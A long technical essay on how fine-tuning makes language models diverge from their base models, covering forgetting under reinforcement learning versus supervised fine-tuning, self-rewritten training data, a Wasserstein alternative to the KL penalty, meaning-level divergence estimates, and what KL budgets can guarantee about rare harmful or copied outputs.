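Two features of reinforcement learning could explain why it diverges less. It trains on the model's own current outputs, which is called on-policy training, and it also lowers the probability of wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues used four methods to test these features separately on the chemistry questions.

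| Source of the training outputs | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own current outputs | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
| Fixed outputs from elsewhere | Supervised fine-tuning | SimPO |

GRPO and 1–0 Reinforce reached the same accuracy as supervised fine-tuning and SimPO with much lower KL divergence, and they caused less forgetting. Training on wrong answers made little difference.

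This fits the earlier result about the exact optimum. A policy that drops the wrong answers and keeps the base model's odds among the correct ones has no wording KL, and no other policy that is always correct has a lower total KL in the usual direction. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the correct policy closest to the base model, under conditions that neural networks do not fully meet. Supervised fine-tuning on another model's solutions has no comparable tendency to stay close to the base model.

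Shenfeld and colleagues say they cannot explain how a larger KL on the new task disrupts older skills. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the KL on the old task limits how much performance on that task can fall. Keeping the KL on the new task low prevents forgetting only if the new data are close enough to the old. A wording change confined to chemistry answers would therefore not affect programming, but the change may spread to the network's other answers.

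### Forgetting after training on the model's own answers

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) also found that reinforcement learning forgets less than supervised fine-tuning, but the link between forgetting and KL was weaker. They trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on one of three tasks: instruction following, general knowledge (the MMLU benchmark) or Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to make a target number. They compared the reinforcement learning method GRPO with supervised fine-tuning on correct answers from either a 70-billion-parameter Llama model or the model itself before training.

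The table shows the results for the two smallest models. Chen and colleagues estimated the KL from the base model to the tuned one on 100 examples. The points lost are the average fall in accuracy on the other tasks, which included mathematics and two safety tests.

| New task and training | Llama: KL | Llama: points lost | Qwen: KL | Qwen: points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, own answers | 52.4 | 6.9 | 25.0 | 3.0 |
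| Instructions, larger model's answers | 61.1 | 26.2 | 47.8 | 6.2 |
| Instructions, GRPO | 2.6 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| MMLU, own answers | 39.3 | 34.6 | 3.0 | 14.0 |
| MMLU, larger model's answers | 48.4 | 28.9 | 9.2 | 11.9 |
| MMLU, GRPO | 4.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Countdown, own answers | 796.7 | 25.3 | 896.1 | 19.5 |
| Countdown, larger model's answers | 1,254.7 | 24.2 | 846.6 | 29.5 |
| Countdown, GRPO | 70.6 | −0.6 | 34.9 | 0.9 |

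The correlation between KL and points lost is 0.52 across all 18 runs, but within a single task it is 0.75 for instruction following and 0.90 for each of the other two tasks. Pooling the tasks lowers the correlation because the KLs on Countdown are much larger than the others. If these KLs are sums over whole outputs, long solutions may account for part of the difference.

But the high correlations within tasks mostly reflect the gap between GRPO and supervised fine-tuning. When we compare only the two supervised sets for the same model and task, the set with the higher KL caused more forgetting in just two of six cases. The size of the KL alone is also a poor guide to forgetting. Qwen lost 14 points at a KL of 3.0 after training on its own MMLU answers, but less than one point at a KL of 34.9 after GRPO on Countdown.

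The losses after training on a model's own answers can't come from another author's wording, because these answers are samples from the model's own distribution with the mistakes removed. However, Chen and colleagues trained for two passes over a fixed set, with at most five answers to each question. A model can overfit to those texts and move away from the distribution that produced them. A lower learning rate reduced the forgetting, but it also reduced the gain on the new task.

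Supervised fine-tuning worked better when Chen and colleagues generated new answers from the current model at the start of each pass. It reached comparable or higher accuracy with little or no forgetting. GRPO runs forgot about as little without the KL penalty as with it, except for the Llama models on instruction following.

Some apparent forgetting may be a change in the form of a model's answers. After supervised fine-tuning on Countdown, the 8-billion-parameter Llama's win rate on a test of general conversation fell from 41.6 percent to zero. A model that answered every message as if it were a number puzzle would get this score even if it had lost no knowledge. Shenfeld and colleagues had the same concern about their benchmarks, so they compared how their models represented Wikipedia passages internally. On a measure where 1 means that two models have the same pattern of similarities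 between passages, similarity to the base model was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning therefore seems to change more than the form of the answers, though changed representations don't necessarily mean lost knowledge.

### The same answers in the model's own words

We can test the effect of wording more directly by rephrasing the training answers without changing their content. Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, had the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2-Chat write its own response to each question, using the original answer as a guide. For mathematics, a program compared the final answers in the two versions and kept the original solution if they differed. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on its rewrites.

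The table shows the results of training on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, in percent.

| Test | Before training | Original solutions | Model's rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 29.4 | 31.9 | 34.4 |
| Programming | 13.4 | 12.2 | 14.6 |
| Safe responses to harmful requests | 99.8 | 82.1 | 87.1 |
| Safe responses with text added to defeat refusals | 88.9 | 54.8 | 65.6 |
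| Win rate in general conversation | 66.0 | 23.4 | 66.7 |

Rewriting fully preserved the conversational win rate but only part of the model's safety. Both measures may depend on wording. A model that has picked up the style of worked arithmetic could win fewer conversational comparisons without losing any knowledge, and scores on general-knowledge benchmarks barely changed with either kind of training. The safety test was based on particular keywords, so it could misclassify a refusal in unusual words.

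Yang and colleagues also trained on mixtures of original answers and rewrites. A larger share of rewrites reduced forgetting and kept the model's outputs closer to those of the original model. The researchers measured this closeness on responses to harmful requests, using shared words and the similarity of sentence embeddings rather than KL. These scores would also fall if the model began to comply instead of refusing, so they do not isolate changes in wording.

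The rewrites may have differed from the originals in content as well as wording. A rewrite with the same final number could still include extra steps or clearer explanations, which could be why the model also learned more mathematics from the rewrites.

In *Patch the Distribution Mismatch*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that such rewrites only partly match the model's usual way of answering. The model is given the original answer when it writes them, but is then trained to produce them from the question alone. A rewrite that is likely when the model has the original answer may be unlikely without it.

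They therefore used reinforcement learning to train a separate rewriter for each model. A rewrite receives a reward only if its final answer is correct and another language model judges its reasoning sound. The reward is larger if the base model, given only the question, assigns the rewrite a high average log-probability per token. A further bonus encourages variety, because the reward would otherwise favour the most probable phrasings, and training on those could narrow the model's wording further.

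Wang and colleagues compared several sets of 50,000 mathematics solutions. The table gives the percentage change in the average mathematics score, followed by the change in the average score on general benchmarks.

| Training solutions | Llama, 1 billion | Llama, 3 billion | Mistral, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | +24 / −17 | +15 / −18 | +45 / −19 |
| Rewrites by the method of Yang and colleagues | +11 / −13 | +5 / −11 | +30 / −13 |
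| Rewrites by the trained rewriter | +22 / −5 | +12 / −5 | +55 / −7 |

The older method reduced forgetting but lost some of the gain in mathematics, so part of its benefit may have come from learning less. The trained rewriter kept most or all of the gain and cut the general loss by 62 to 74 percent. *RAFT* (2026) also attributes forgetting to answers far from the model's natural style. It adds a filter for rewrites because their meaning can drift from the original.

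Rewriting did not help in a test that used documents instead of answers. Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, trained four models on invented news stories or on biomedical texts. In one condition, each model first rephrased the documents itself. Training on these rephrasings led to worse instruction following than training on the originals in all eight combinations of model and dataset. Across instruction following, mathematics and programming, rephrasing was worse in 17 of 24 comparisons and better in 6. In the most extreme case, Qwen3-8B's instruction-following score fell from 85.5 to 75.5 after training on the originals and to 49.9 after training on its own rephrasings.

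Wang and colleagues' argument may explain this failure. A chat model can easily write a news story when asked to rephrase one, but it would rarely begin one unprompted, so training on the story without the request could still pull the model away from its usual behaviour. The skills that declined most were those that post-training had improved most, which Padmanabhan and colleagues take as a sign that fine-tuning pushes a model back toward its pretrained state.

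They also checked whether per-token KL on the training data predicted forgetting. The four correlations for the news stories were positive, from 0.22 to 0.54, but three of the four for the biomedical texts were negative. Each correlation rests on only six results and would have to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant by the usual test, so these correlations don't show whether the link exists.

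Padmanabhan and colleagues got better results with a different method, which keeps the document's text but changes the training targets. A frozen copy of the model reads the start of a document and assigns probabilities to the tokens of a later sentence. The model then learns to match those probabilities without seeing the start. If the sentence contains "large", but the copy gives "large" and "big" a probability of 0.5 each, ordinary fine-tuning would push the probability of "large" toward 1, while this method trains the model to give each word 0.5. The model can therefore learn the facts without copying the author's choice of synonym.

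On the news stories, the method raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on the new facts from 15.5 to 44.2 percent, while its instruction-following score fell from 80.7 to 77.7. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy to 40.9 percent, but the instruction-following score fell to 65.8. With a lower learning rate, ordinary fine-tuning kept that score at 76.7 but reached only 36.3 percent accuracy.

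### Does rewording cause the damage?

One of two plausible explanations is that wording KL reflects real damage, because the changes that shift a model's phrasing also disturb its other skills. The digit experiment supports this explanation, since the labels differed only in which correct answer they favoured. The success of training on probabilities instead of exact words is also consistent with it.

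Alternatively, unfamiliar text may cause both the divergence and the forgetting. A token to which the model assigns low probability produces a larger update than a likely one, so training on many such tokens could damage older skills whether or not the model's style changes. On this view, rewriting helps because it removes unlikely tokens. This would also explain why rewriting can fail when the text remains unlikely in its new setting.

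Neither explanation covers every result. Chen and colleagues' models forgot a lot after training on their own answers, even though those answers were familiar and the KL was only 3.0 in one case. Learning another author's wording may also do little harm if something else limits how much the model changes. *SelfAug* (2025) describes fine-tuning on the original training data while keeping the model's predictions for the input text close to what they were before. This reduced forgetting and worked at least as well as ordinary fine-tuning on the new task.

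An experiment could separate the two explanations by changing a model's phrasing without using unfamiliar text. Researchers would sample correct answers from the model, find places where it assigns two phrasings equal probability, such as "big" and "large", and edit the answers to always use the same one. The edited text would be about as familiar to the model as the originals, but a model that learned the preference completely at 40 such places would gain 27.7 nats of wording KL.

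Researchers would compare training on the edited answers with training on unedited samples and on another author's answers of the same content and length. All three groups would need to reach the same accuracy on the new task. The model's own samples would have to be refreshed during training, because fixed sets cause forgetting, and the tests of older skills would have to accept answers in any format. If wording KL causes the forgetting, the edited answers should cause about as much as the other author's answers at the same KL. If unfamiliar text causes it, the edited answers should cause little more than the unedited samples.

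## A penalty that charges less for near-synonyms

To avoid penalizing harmless rewording, a developer could use a penalty that depends on how similar two words are. KL divergence ignores similarity because it treats tokens as unrelated labels. *Semantic-Aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Na, Na et al., 2026) replaces KL divergence with a distance that stays small when probability moves between similar tokens.

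Their example is a question about a picture of a small cat. The base model's most likely answer is "cat", while one tuned model's is "kitten" and another's is "table". Suppose each model gives its most likely answer a probability of 0.9 and the other two words 0.05 each. The per-token KL from the base model is then 2.46 nats for both tuned models, although "kitten" is nearly the same answer as "cat" and "table" is wrong. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is also the same for both.

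The Wasserstein distance is the least cost of turning one distribution into the other by moving probability between tokens:

$$W(\pi,\pi_{\text{base}})=\min_{P}\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\,C_{ij}$$

Here $C_{ij}$ is the cost of moving one unit of probability between tokens *i* and *j*, and $P_{ij}$ is the amount moved. The amounts moved from each token must add up to its probability under the policy, and the amounts moved to each token must add up to its probability under the base model. If the cost is 0.2 between "cat" and "kitten" and 1 between "table" and either animal, the distance is 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.17 for the "kitten" model and 0.85 for the "table" model.

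Na and colleagues define the cost as the straight-line distance between two tokens' embeddings in the base model. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token inside the network. The costs stay fixed during training.

### From a distance to a charge for each token

Finding the cheapest plan exactly is too slow to do at every position of every output. Na and colleagues therefore subtract an entropy term, which makes the problem smoother and easier to solve:

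$$\min_{P}\Big\{\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\,C_{ij}-\frac{1}{\lambda}H(P)\Big\}$$

The entropy *H*(*P*) is higher when the transport plan spreads probability over many pairs of tokens. A larger λ reduces the entropy's influence and brings the result closer to the ordinary Wasserstein distance. The paper uses λ = 100.

PPO needs a penalty for each token the policy samples, but the distance describes the whole distribution. The dual form of the problem assigns each token a value φ, which measures how much the distance would rise if the policy gave that token slightly more probability. The penalty for a sampled token is beta times its φ. In the example, without the entropy term, φ is 0.2 higher for "kitten" than for "cat" in the first tuned model, and 1 higher for "table" than for "cat" in the second. With KL, the log-ratio is 2.89 nats for each model's most likely word.

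To find the prices, a program uses the Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm. It starts from a table with entries $K_{ij}=\exp(-\lambda C_{ij})$, which are large for similar tokens, and repeats two updates:

$$u\leftarrow\frac{\pi}{Kv},\qquad v\leftarrow\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}}{K^{\top}u}$$

The divisions are entry by entry. The update of *u* rescales the rows of the table to add up to the policy's probabilities, and the update of *v* rescales the columns to match the base model's. Each update slightly disturbs the sums set by the other, but the table converges to the best plan. The penalty for token *i* is (1/λ) log $u_i$. The paper gives this formula with a minus sign, which contradicts its definition of *u*. The penalties it reports rise with the KL penalty, so the experiments probably used the correct sign.

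Adding the same constant to every token's penalty at a position leaves the distance unchanged, and Na and colleagues argue that training can ignore it. This is true for a choice between two tokens at the same position. But PPO also takes later penalties into account when it updates a token, and a longer answer accumulates more of these constants. The constants could therefore favour longer or shorter answers, depending on how the algorithm sets them.

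For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the full cost table would have 10 billion entries. Na and colleagues make it manageable with two truncations. They keep costs only for each token's 512 nearest neighbours and treat all other tokens as infinitely far away. At each position, they also keep only the 128 most probable tokens under each model, plus the sampled token, and combine the remaining probability into a single dummy entry. The algorithm then handles at most 258 entries at a time.

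With these truncations, 1,000 training steps took 4.59 hours instead of 4.48 with KL, an increase of 2.5 percent. Peak memory use grew more, from 64 to 79 gigabytes in a test on one processor, mostly because of the stored costs.

### What the best policy would do with cheap synonyms

Under the KL penalty, a small difference in reward between two words shifts their odds slightly. The exact Wasserstein penalty has a threshold instead. For a single choice of token, the best policy moves all of the base model's probability for each token to whichever token has the highest reward minus beta times its distance from the original token.

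Suppose beta is 0.05 and the reward model scores "kitten" 0.02 higher than "cat". The penalty for moving probability between them is 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01, which is less than the gain in reward, so the best policy moves all of the probability of "cat" to "kitten". If the reward model instead scores "table" 0.02 higher than "cat", the penalty is 0.05, which is more than the gain, and the policy doesn't change. With a KL penalty and the same beta, a gap of 0.02 would multiply the odds of the higher-scoring word relative to "cat" by 1.5, whether that word is "kitten" or "table". The entropy term softens the threshold, but with λ at 100 it makes almost no difference here.

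The penalty therefore discourages large changes of meaning but does little to stop the policy from shifting toward synonyms that the reward model scores higher. A policy trained with it could have a higher wording KL than one trained with the usual penalty. That may be acceptable if the developer cares only about meaning, but the penalty won't preserve variety in phrasing.

### Win rates against KL

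Na and colleagues trained Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter Google model, to summarise Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset) and to reply in conversations (HH-RLHF). They used PPO with the same reward model throughout and chose beta for each penalty from eight values. To compare two policies, they drew 50 prompts and asked GPT-4 which policy's response to each was better, and they repeated this five times.

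| Comparison | Summaries | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty against base model | 0.848 | 0.828 |
| Wasserstein penalty against base model | 0.924 | 0.852 |
| Wasserstein against KL | 0.608 | 0.616 |
| Forward KL against KL | 0.040 | 0.564 |
| Chi-squared against KL | 0.540 | 0.344 |
| Total variation against KL | 0.052 | 0.376 |

With 250 judgments, a win rate near 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.03, so the Wasserstein policy's lead over KL is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of prompts. The repeats did not involve retraining, so they do not measure how much the result varies between training runs. The win rate over KL was lower with other models. It was 0.532 with Gemma-7B on summaries, about one standard error above 0.5 if the evaluation was the same size, and 0.560 with a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model on conversations. On 5,000 programming problems, a 7-billion-parameter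 code model solved 8.79 percent with the Wasserstein penalty and 8.32 percent with KL, a difference of about 24 problems.

The algorithm's settings give another reason for caution. Raising the number of Sinkhorn iterations from 10 to 30 should make the distance more accurate, but it lowered the win rate over KL on summaries from 0.608 to 0.536. Keeping 256 tokens per model instead of 128 lowered it from 0.608 to 0.584. These drops could be noise, but noise of that size would also make the original lead less certain. Five iterations were clearly too few, with a win rate of only 0.328.

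Most of the improvement on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, is possible without information about similarity. The Wasserstein policy scored 4.27 and the KL policy 4.00, but policies trained with two other penalties that don't account for similarity scored 4.25 and 4.26.

A test in which every pair of different tokens is equally far apart would be more informative. With all distances equal to 1, the Wasserstein distance becomes the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. The total variation penalty did worse than KL on both datasets, but its formula may have put it at a disadvantage. Suppose the base model gives "big" and "large" 0.5 each and the policy gives them 0.4 and 0.6. The formula gives a penalty of 0.125 for "big" and 0.083 for "large", which average to the correct distance of 0.10 when weighted by the policy's probabilities.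 If PPO treats these penalties as ordinary rewards, it will make "big" even rarer and move the policy further from the base model. A fairer test would keep the Wasserstein penalty but shuffle the distances among tokens.

### How the new penalty differs from KL

On the summaries, the two penalties had a correlation of 0.917 during training, so they shared about 84 percent of their variation. After Na and colleagues scaled both by their chosen betas, the Wasserstein penalty rose by 0.579 for each unit of KL penalty, so it was usually smaller. This slope depends on the choice of betas, so it doesn't show that wording accounted for the remaining 42 percent of the KL.

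They also checked whether the penalties tracked BERTScore, which measures the similarity of two texts by comparing the embeddings of their words in context. For each pair of responses from the base model and the policy, a lower penalty should go with a higher score. On summaries, the correlation was 0.216 for the Wasserstein penalty and 0.173 for KL, and on conversations it was 0.175 and 0.017. The Wasserstein penalty tracked BERTScore more closely, especially on conversations, but explained less than 5 percent of the variation in the score on either dataset.

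One likely reason is that the penalty compares single tokens at one position. Suppose the base model would begin an answer with "Paris is the capital" and the policy begins with "The capital is Paris". The first tokens, "Paris" and "The", are not near-synonyms, so the penalty is high even though the meaning is the same. An inserted phrase such as "As you may know" causes the same problem. Extra length can also add to the penalty, since the end symbol has no near-synonym and a longer answer has more positions at which the models can differ. Small penalties for near-synonyms also add up. If each of 40 switches between "big" and "large" moves 0.4 of the probability, at a penalty of 0.2 per unit of probability moved, the total is 3.2. Three times as many switches would triple it.

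Embedding distance is also a poor substitute for meaning. Words that appear in similar contexts tend to have similar embeddings, even opposites such as "increase" and "decrease". Each token has the same embedding in every sentence, so "bank" has the same neighbours whether it means a riverbank or a lender. When Na and colleagues trained Gemma-2B with distances from Gemma-7B, a better model, the win rate over KL fell from 0.608 to 0.556.

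One of their own examples shows how a small difference between tokens can change an answer. The prompt asks for the largest fair in Massachusetts, and the policy begins, "The largest fairs in Massachusetts include". At "fairs", the KL penalty is large, while the Wasserstein penalty is small because the competing words are similar. But the plural commits the model to a list when the user asked for one fair. The swap experiments showed that even words that look interchangeable can lead to different calculations in reasoning tasks.

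### Grouping whole answers by meaning

We can avoid comparing single tokens by sampling complete answers. For each prompt, we draw answers from both models, pool them, sort them into groups with the same meaning and compare how often each model's answers fall into each group. For agents, the surrounding program can do the sorting, as described earlier. For ordinary text, researchers usually sort with the mutual entailment test that Kuhn and colleagues developed for semantic entropy. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) identifies a 2024 article by Farquhar and colleagues as the journal version of that work.

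With $\hat P(c)$ for the share of the policy's answers in group *c*, the estimated meaning-level KL is

$$\sum_c \hat P(c)\,\log\frac{\hat P(c)}{\hat P_{\text{base}}(c)}$$

In the earlier example with 40 choices of phrasing, the average log-ratio over 1,000 outputs was too noisy to detect the meaning-level KL of 0.044 nats. Correctly grouping 1,000 answers from each model by meaning reduces the standard error from 0.13 to about 0.015 nats, because variation in phrasing no longer adds to it.

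Each meaning's share should be the unweighted fraction of sampled answers that express it. Some versions of semantic entropy, including the one in *Semantic Energy* (2025), weight each sampled answer by its probability, which suits some ways of detecting errors but misleads here. Suppose two meanings are equally likely, but one has a single phrasing with a probability of 0.5 and the other has 50 phrasings with a probability of 0.01 each. In a sample of ten answers, five for each meaning, the weighted share of the first meaning is 98 percent. If a model only became more consistent in how it phrased one answer, that answer's weighted share would rise as if the answer had become more likely.

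### Measurements of drift in 2025 and 2026

In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) used this method to check that fine-tuning had changed only how a model expresses confidence. They trained models to add phrases such as "it is very likely that" to their answers, depending on how often the model gave the same answer. If a base model opened with such a phrase once in 1,000 answers and the tuned model always did, the phrase alone would add at least 6.9 nats of KL.

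For each trivia question, the researchers drew 20 answers from the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model before training and 20 after it. A language model sorted the 40 answers into groups, and the researchers calculated what share of each model's answers fell into each group. They then measured the difference between the two sets of shares with total variation distance instead of KL. A practical advantage of this distance is that it stays finite when a group contains answers from only one model.

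They also compared two separate samples from the same base model as a control, because small samples differ by chance. If a model gives one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, the measured distance between two sets of 20 answers will average nearly 0.08. The distances after training were close to those in the control. Adding the phrase at the end of an answer shifted the answers less than asking the original model to express its uncertainty. Accuracy on three sets of questions fell by at most 3.6 percentage points.

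This is good evidence that a model can change its phrasing substantially without changing its answers much, but the conclusion depends on what counts as an answer. Eikema and colleagues told the judge to ignore expressions of uncertainty. The tuned model used "impossible" in about a third of its answers, so "It is impossible that she directed the film" could be grouped with "She directed the film". Grouping them makes sense when studying which name the model favours, but a reader would take the two sentences as opposites.

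In *VISTA*, Liao, Deng and Ren (2026) compare models that answer questions about images. They pool the models' answers, group those that entail each other, and measure how far one model's distribution over the groups is from the average of its peers. A model receives a high suspicion score if its answers are both unusual and nearly all the same. To test the score, they made 15 altered versions of three models by fine-tuning them to speak negatively about particular companies. The method flagged 14 of these, but only 1 of 15 unaltered models and 2 of 15 that had undergone harmless fine-tuning. The implanted changes were large, however, with negative answers about the target companies rising from 7 to 85 percent in one model. Because the method compares models with each other, it would miss a change that they all shared.

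Grouping outputs by meaning can also show whether training reduces the variety of a model's ideas or just of its phrasing. In *BODHI*, Saha, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had models continue partly finished solutions to mathematics problems. Models trained with verifiable rewards produced fewer distinct continuations than models trained on another model's solutions, even after grouping by meaning, so the loss of variety was not just stylistic. But this compares how varied each model's output is, not how far each model has drifted. If training reverses a model's split between two answers from 90–10 to 10–90, its semantic entropy stays the same.

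Other researchers use measures that take less compute. *SAHOO* (2026) tracks the embedding distance between an old response and a new one separately from changes in word frequencies. But two responses to the same prompt can differ by chance, so a single distance doesn't show whether the model has changed.

### Grouping errors and rare answers

Wrongly splitting one meaning into several groups can only raise the true KL between the shares, and merging different meanings can only lower it. Splits are a particular problem when fine-tuning lengthens answers, because entailment models often separate short answers from long ones with the same meaning.

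Merging can hide a changed answer. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) describes a version that groups answers whose embeddings have a similarity above 0.75. With the general-purpose encoders that Hoche and colleagues tested, the average similarity exceeded this threshold even for answers that differed in the key fact.

Even careful automatic grouping of answers agrees only partly with human judgment. Eikema and colleagues compared their automatic groups with manual ones for ten questions. The two groupings scored 0.96 on the Rand index, which is the share of answer pairs that both put together or both keep apart. That score is high partly because most pairs belong apart. Corrected for chance, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect, it fell to 0.48. They consider the procedure reliable, but the corrected score suggests considerable disagreement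 about which answers belong together.

There may be no single correct way to group answers. *Calibrated?* (2026), which groups answers to medical questions, calls the task "inherently underdetermined" because several groupings can be valid at different levels of detail. The groups also depend on the rule for combining matches. Liao and colleagues put two answers in the same group if a chain of matching answers connects them. The order of the answers doesn't affect the groups, as it can with Kuhn and colleagues' method, but a series of small additions can put answers with quite different meanings in the same group.

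Larger samples reduce the noise but take more comparisons to group. Comparing every pair takes 780 comparisons for 40 answers and about 2 million for 2,000. Kuhn and colleagues compare each answer with one member of each group, which takes far fewer comparisons if there are only a few groups. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) reports a Bayesian method that detects errors equally well with 41 percent fewer samples, but the method estimates the entropy of one model, not the difference between two.

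No grouping method can count answers that never appear in the sample. Suppose training raises the probability of a certain kind of answer from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. This hundredfold increase adds only 0.036 nats to the meaning-level KL. A sample of 20 answers from the tuned model has an 82 percent chance of containing none of this kind. With 1,000 answers from each model, the tuned model will produce about ten of this kind, but the base model will probably produce none, and the formula above then gives infinity. If half a count is added to each group, a common remedy, the estimated increase is about twentyfold instead of a hundredfold, and it depends on the size of the sample. A researcher would need about 30,000 samples from the base model for that prompt to have a 95 percent chance of seeing such an answer at least once.

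## Limits on rare harmful outputs derived from a divergence budget

If a base model is rarely harmful and a tuned model diverges from it very little, the tuned model must be rarely harmful too. A developer could use a divergence budget as a safety limit without finding the harmful outputs. But the guarantee fails once the divergence reaches a certain number of nats, and ordinary changes of phrasing can add that much within a few hundred tokens.

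### The bound and its threshold

Take one prompt and sort the possible outputs into two classes, harmful and not harmful. Let *q* be the base model's probability of a harmful output and *p* the policy's. As with classes of meaning, the KL within each class can't be negative, so the KL between the two rates of harm is at most the sequence-level KL, *K*:

$$p\log\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}\;\le\;K$$

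The left side rises as *p* rises above *q*, so the highest harm rate the budget allows is the *p* at which the two sides are equal. At *p* = 1 the left side is log(1/*q*), so a budget of at least log(1/*q*) permits a policy that is always harmful. No better bound follows from *K* alone, because a policy can reach this one by producing harmful outputs more often while wording both harmful and harmless outputs exactly as the base model would.

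For a base model that is harmful once in a million outputs, the threshold is log(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats.

| KL budget | Highest possible rate of harm |
|---|---|
| 0.044 nats | 0.6% |
| 1 nat | 9.5% |
| 2 nats | 18% |
| 5 nats | 41% |
| 10 nats | 76% |
| 13.8 nats or more | 100% |

The tuned model with 40 altered choices of phrasing diverged by 14.8 nats, which is past the threshold, so its total KL gives no guarantee about the rate of harm. Its meaning-level KL was only 0.044 nats, which would cap that rate at about 0.6 percent. The cap holds only if each class of meaning is entirely harmful or entirely harmless. Otherwise the model could shift probability from harmless to harmful outputs within a class without changing the meaning-level KL.

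Even 0.6 percent is nearly 6,000 times the base model's rate. The cap is loose because KL averages the log-ratio over outputs, so a policy can have a very large log-ratio on a few of them. With a budget of 2 nats, the worst policy has a log-ratio of 12.1 on the 18 percent of its outputs that are harmful and −0.2 on the rest.

A safer base model helps little. If it were harmful once in a trillion outputs instead of once in a million, the cap on the fine-tuned model's rate of harmful outputs at 2 nats would fall only from 18 to 8 percent. The forum post *to limit impact limit kl divergence*, which derives a similar cap on the probability of a catastrophe, describes bounds relative to the weaker model's own rate as very weak.

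A limit on the largest log-ratio of any output, instead of the average, is much stricter. If that limit is *K* nats, *p* is at most *e*<sup>*K*</sup> times *q*, so when *q* is one in a million, a limit of 2 nats allows at most 7.4 harmful outputs in a million. Both kinds of limit stop restricting *p* at about 13.8 nats, since *e*<sup>13.8</sup> is about a million.

The budget also has to hold for each prompt. If a developer only knows that the KL averages 0.044 nats over all prompts, the policy could be harmful every time on about one prompt in 310 and match the base model on all the others.

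### Near access-freeness

Researchers have used bounds of this kind to limit copying of copyrighted text and images. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, call a model *k*-near access-free if, for every prompt and every protected work, it diverges by at most *k* bits from a "safe" model that never trained on that work. If *k* limits the largest log-ratio, the model produces the rare output, here a close copy of the work, at most 2<sup>*k*</sup> times as often as the safe model does. For a similar result with KL, Vyas and colleagues assume that the log-ratio is nearly always close to its average, which excludes a model that behaves normally on most outputs and copies on a few.

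To build such a model, they split the training data so that each protected work is in only one half, and train a model on each half. They then combine the two models, for example by taking the lower of their probabilities for each output and rescaling. If only one model has memorised a work, the combined model rarely reproduces it.

For images, they set a limit on the whole output, which gave a total budget of just under 501 bits per image. For text, they combined two 350-million-parameter models at each token, which gave an average budget per token of 0.058 bits measured by KL and 0.228 bits measured by the largest log-ratio.

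Whether these budgets are small depends on how improbable a copy is under the safe model. Vyas and colleagues estimate that an exact copy of a small image from their experiments has a probability of about 2<sup>−7,680</sup>, so a budget of 501 bits still leaves it practically impossible. A copy of a text becomes less probable with every token. At the text models' average of 3.2 bits a token, a 200-token passage has a probability of about 2<sup>−645</sup>, while the larger budget totals only 46 bits. This calculation assumes that each passage matches the average, which Vyas and colleagues acknowledge is not strictly true.

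Many other harms don't become less probable as answers get longer. The first few words of an answer may determine whether it gives dangerous instructions, so the base model's rate of harm could be one in a million at both 50 tokens and 500. If the budget is set per token, the total grows with length and eventually passes the threshold.

### A budget that grows with every token

In *Anchored Decoding* (2026), He, Hayase and colleagues apply near access-freeness to existing models. They pair a strong "risky" model, which may have memorised protected books, with a small safe model that they trained only on openly licensed text. At each token, the method mixes the two models' probabilities to get as close to the risky model as a KL budget allows. Unspent budget carries over to later tokens, and the method starts with a smaller budget if the risky model seems to have memorised the prompt. By the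 chain rule, the total budget is the rate per token times the maximum length. The experiments used rates from 0.1 to 20 nats per token and a maximum of 200 tokens, so the total budgets ranged from 20 to 4,000 nats.

The table converts some of these budgets to nats and shows how soon each would reach the threshold for a one-in-a-million harm.

| Budget | Rate per token | Total over 200 tokens | Reaches 13.8 nats after |
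|---|---|---|---|
| Vyas and colleagues, KL | 0.04 nats | 8 nats | 344 tokens |
| Vyas and colleagues, largest log-ratio | 0.16 nats | 32 nats | 88 tokens |
| He and colleagues, low rate | 0.5 nats | 100 nats | 28 tokens |
| He and colleagues, higher rate | 3 nats | 600 nats | 5 tokens |

*What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?* (Vijayavallabh, 2026) checks what the totals guarantee for actual books. Under the same safe model, a typical 50-token stretch of protected text has a probability of *e*<sup>−159.8</sup>, so 159.8 nats is the threshold at which a budget stops limiting the chance of reproducing it. A budget of 100 nats caps that chance at 63 percent, and 600 nats gives no cap. At the higher rate, the method actually used 165 nats on average, which is also above the threshold.

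A budget can reduce copying even when it gives no guarantee. He et al. tested continuations of copyrighted novels, using settings that closed at least three quarters of the gap in copying between the risky and the safe model. At the best of these settings, the share of supported claims in generated biographies was 0.53, against 0.09 for the safe model alone. Vijayavallabh found that memorising models began to reproduce long passages only when the budget per token reached 0.88 to 1.17 times the safe model's average surprise per token on the passage. The guarantee for a 50-token stretch had already stopped holding when the budget per token was less than a fifth of that surprise.

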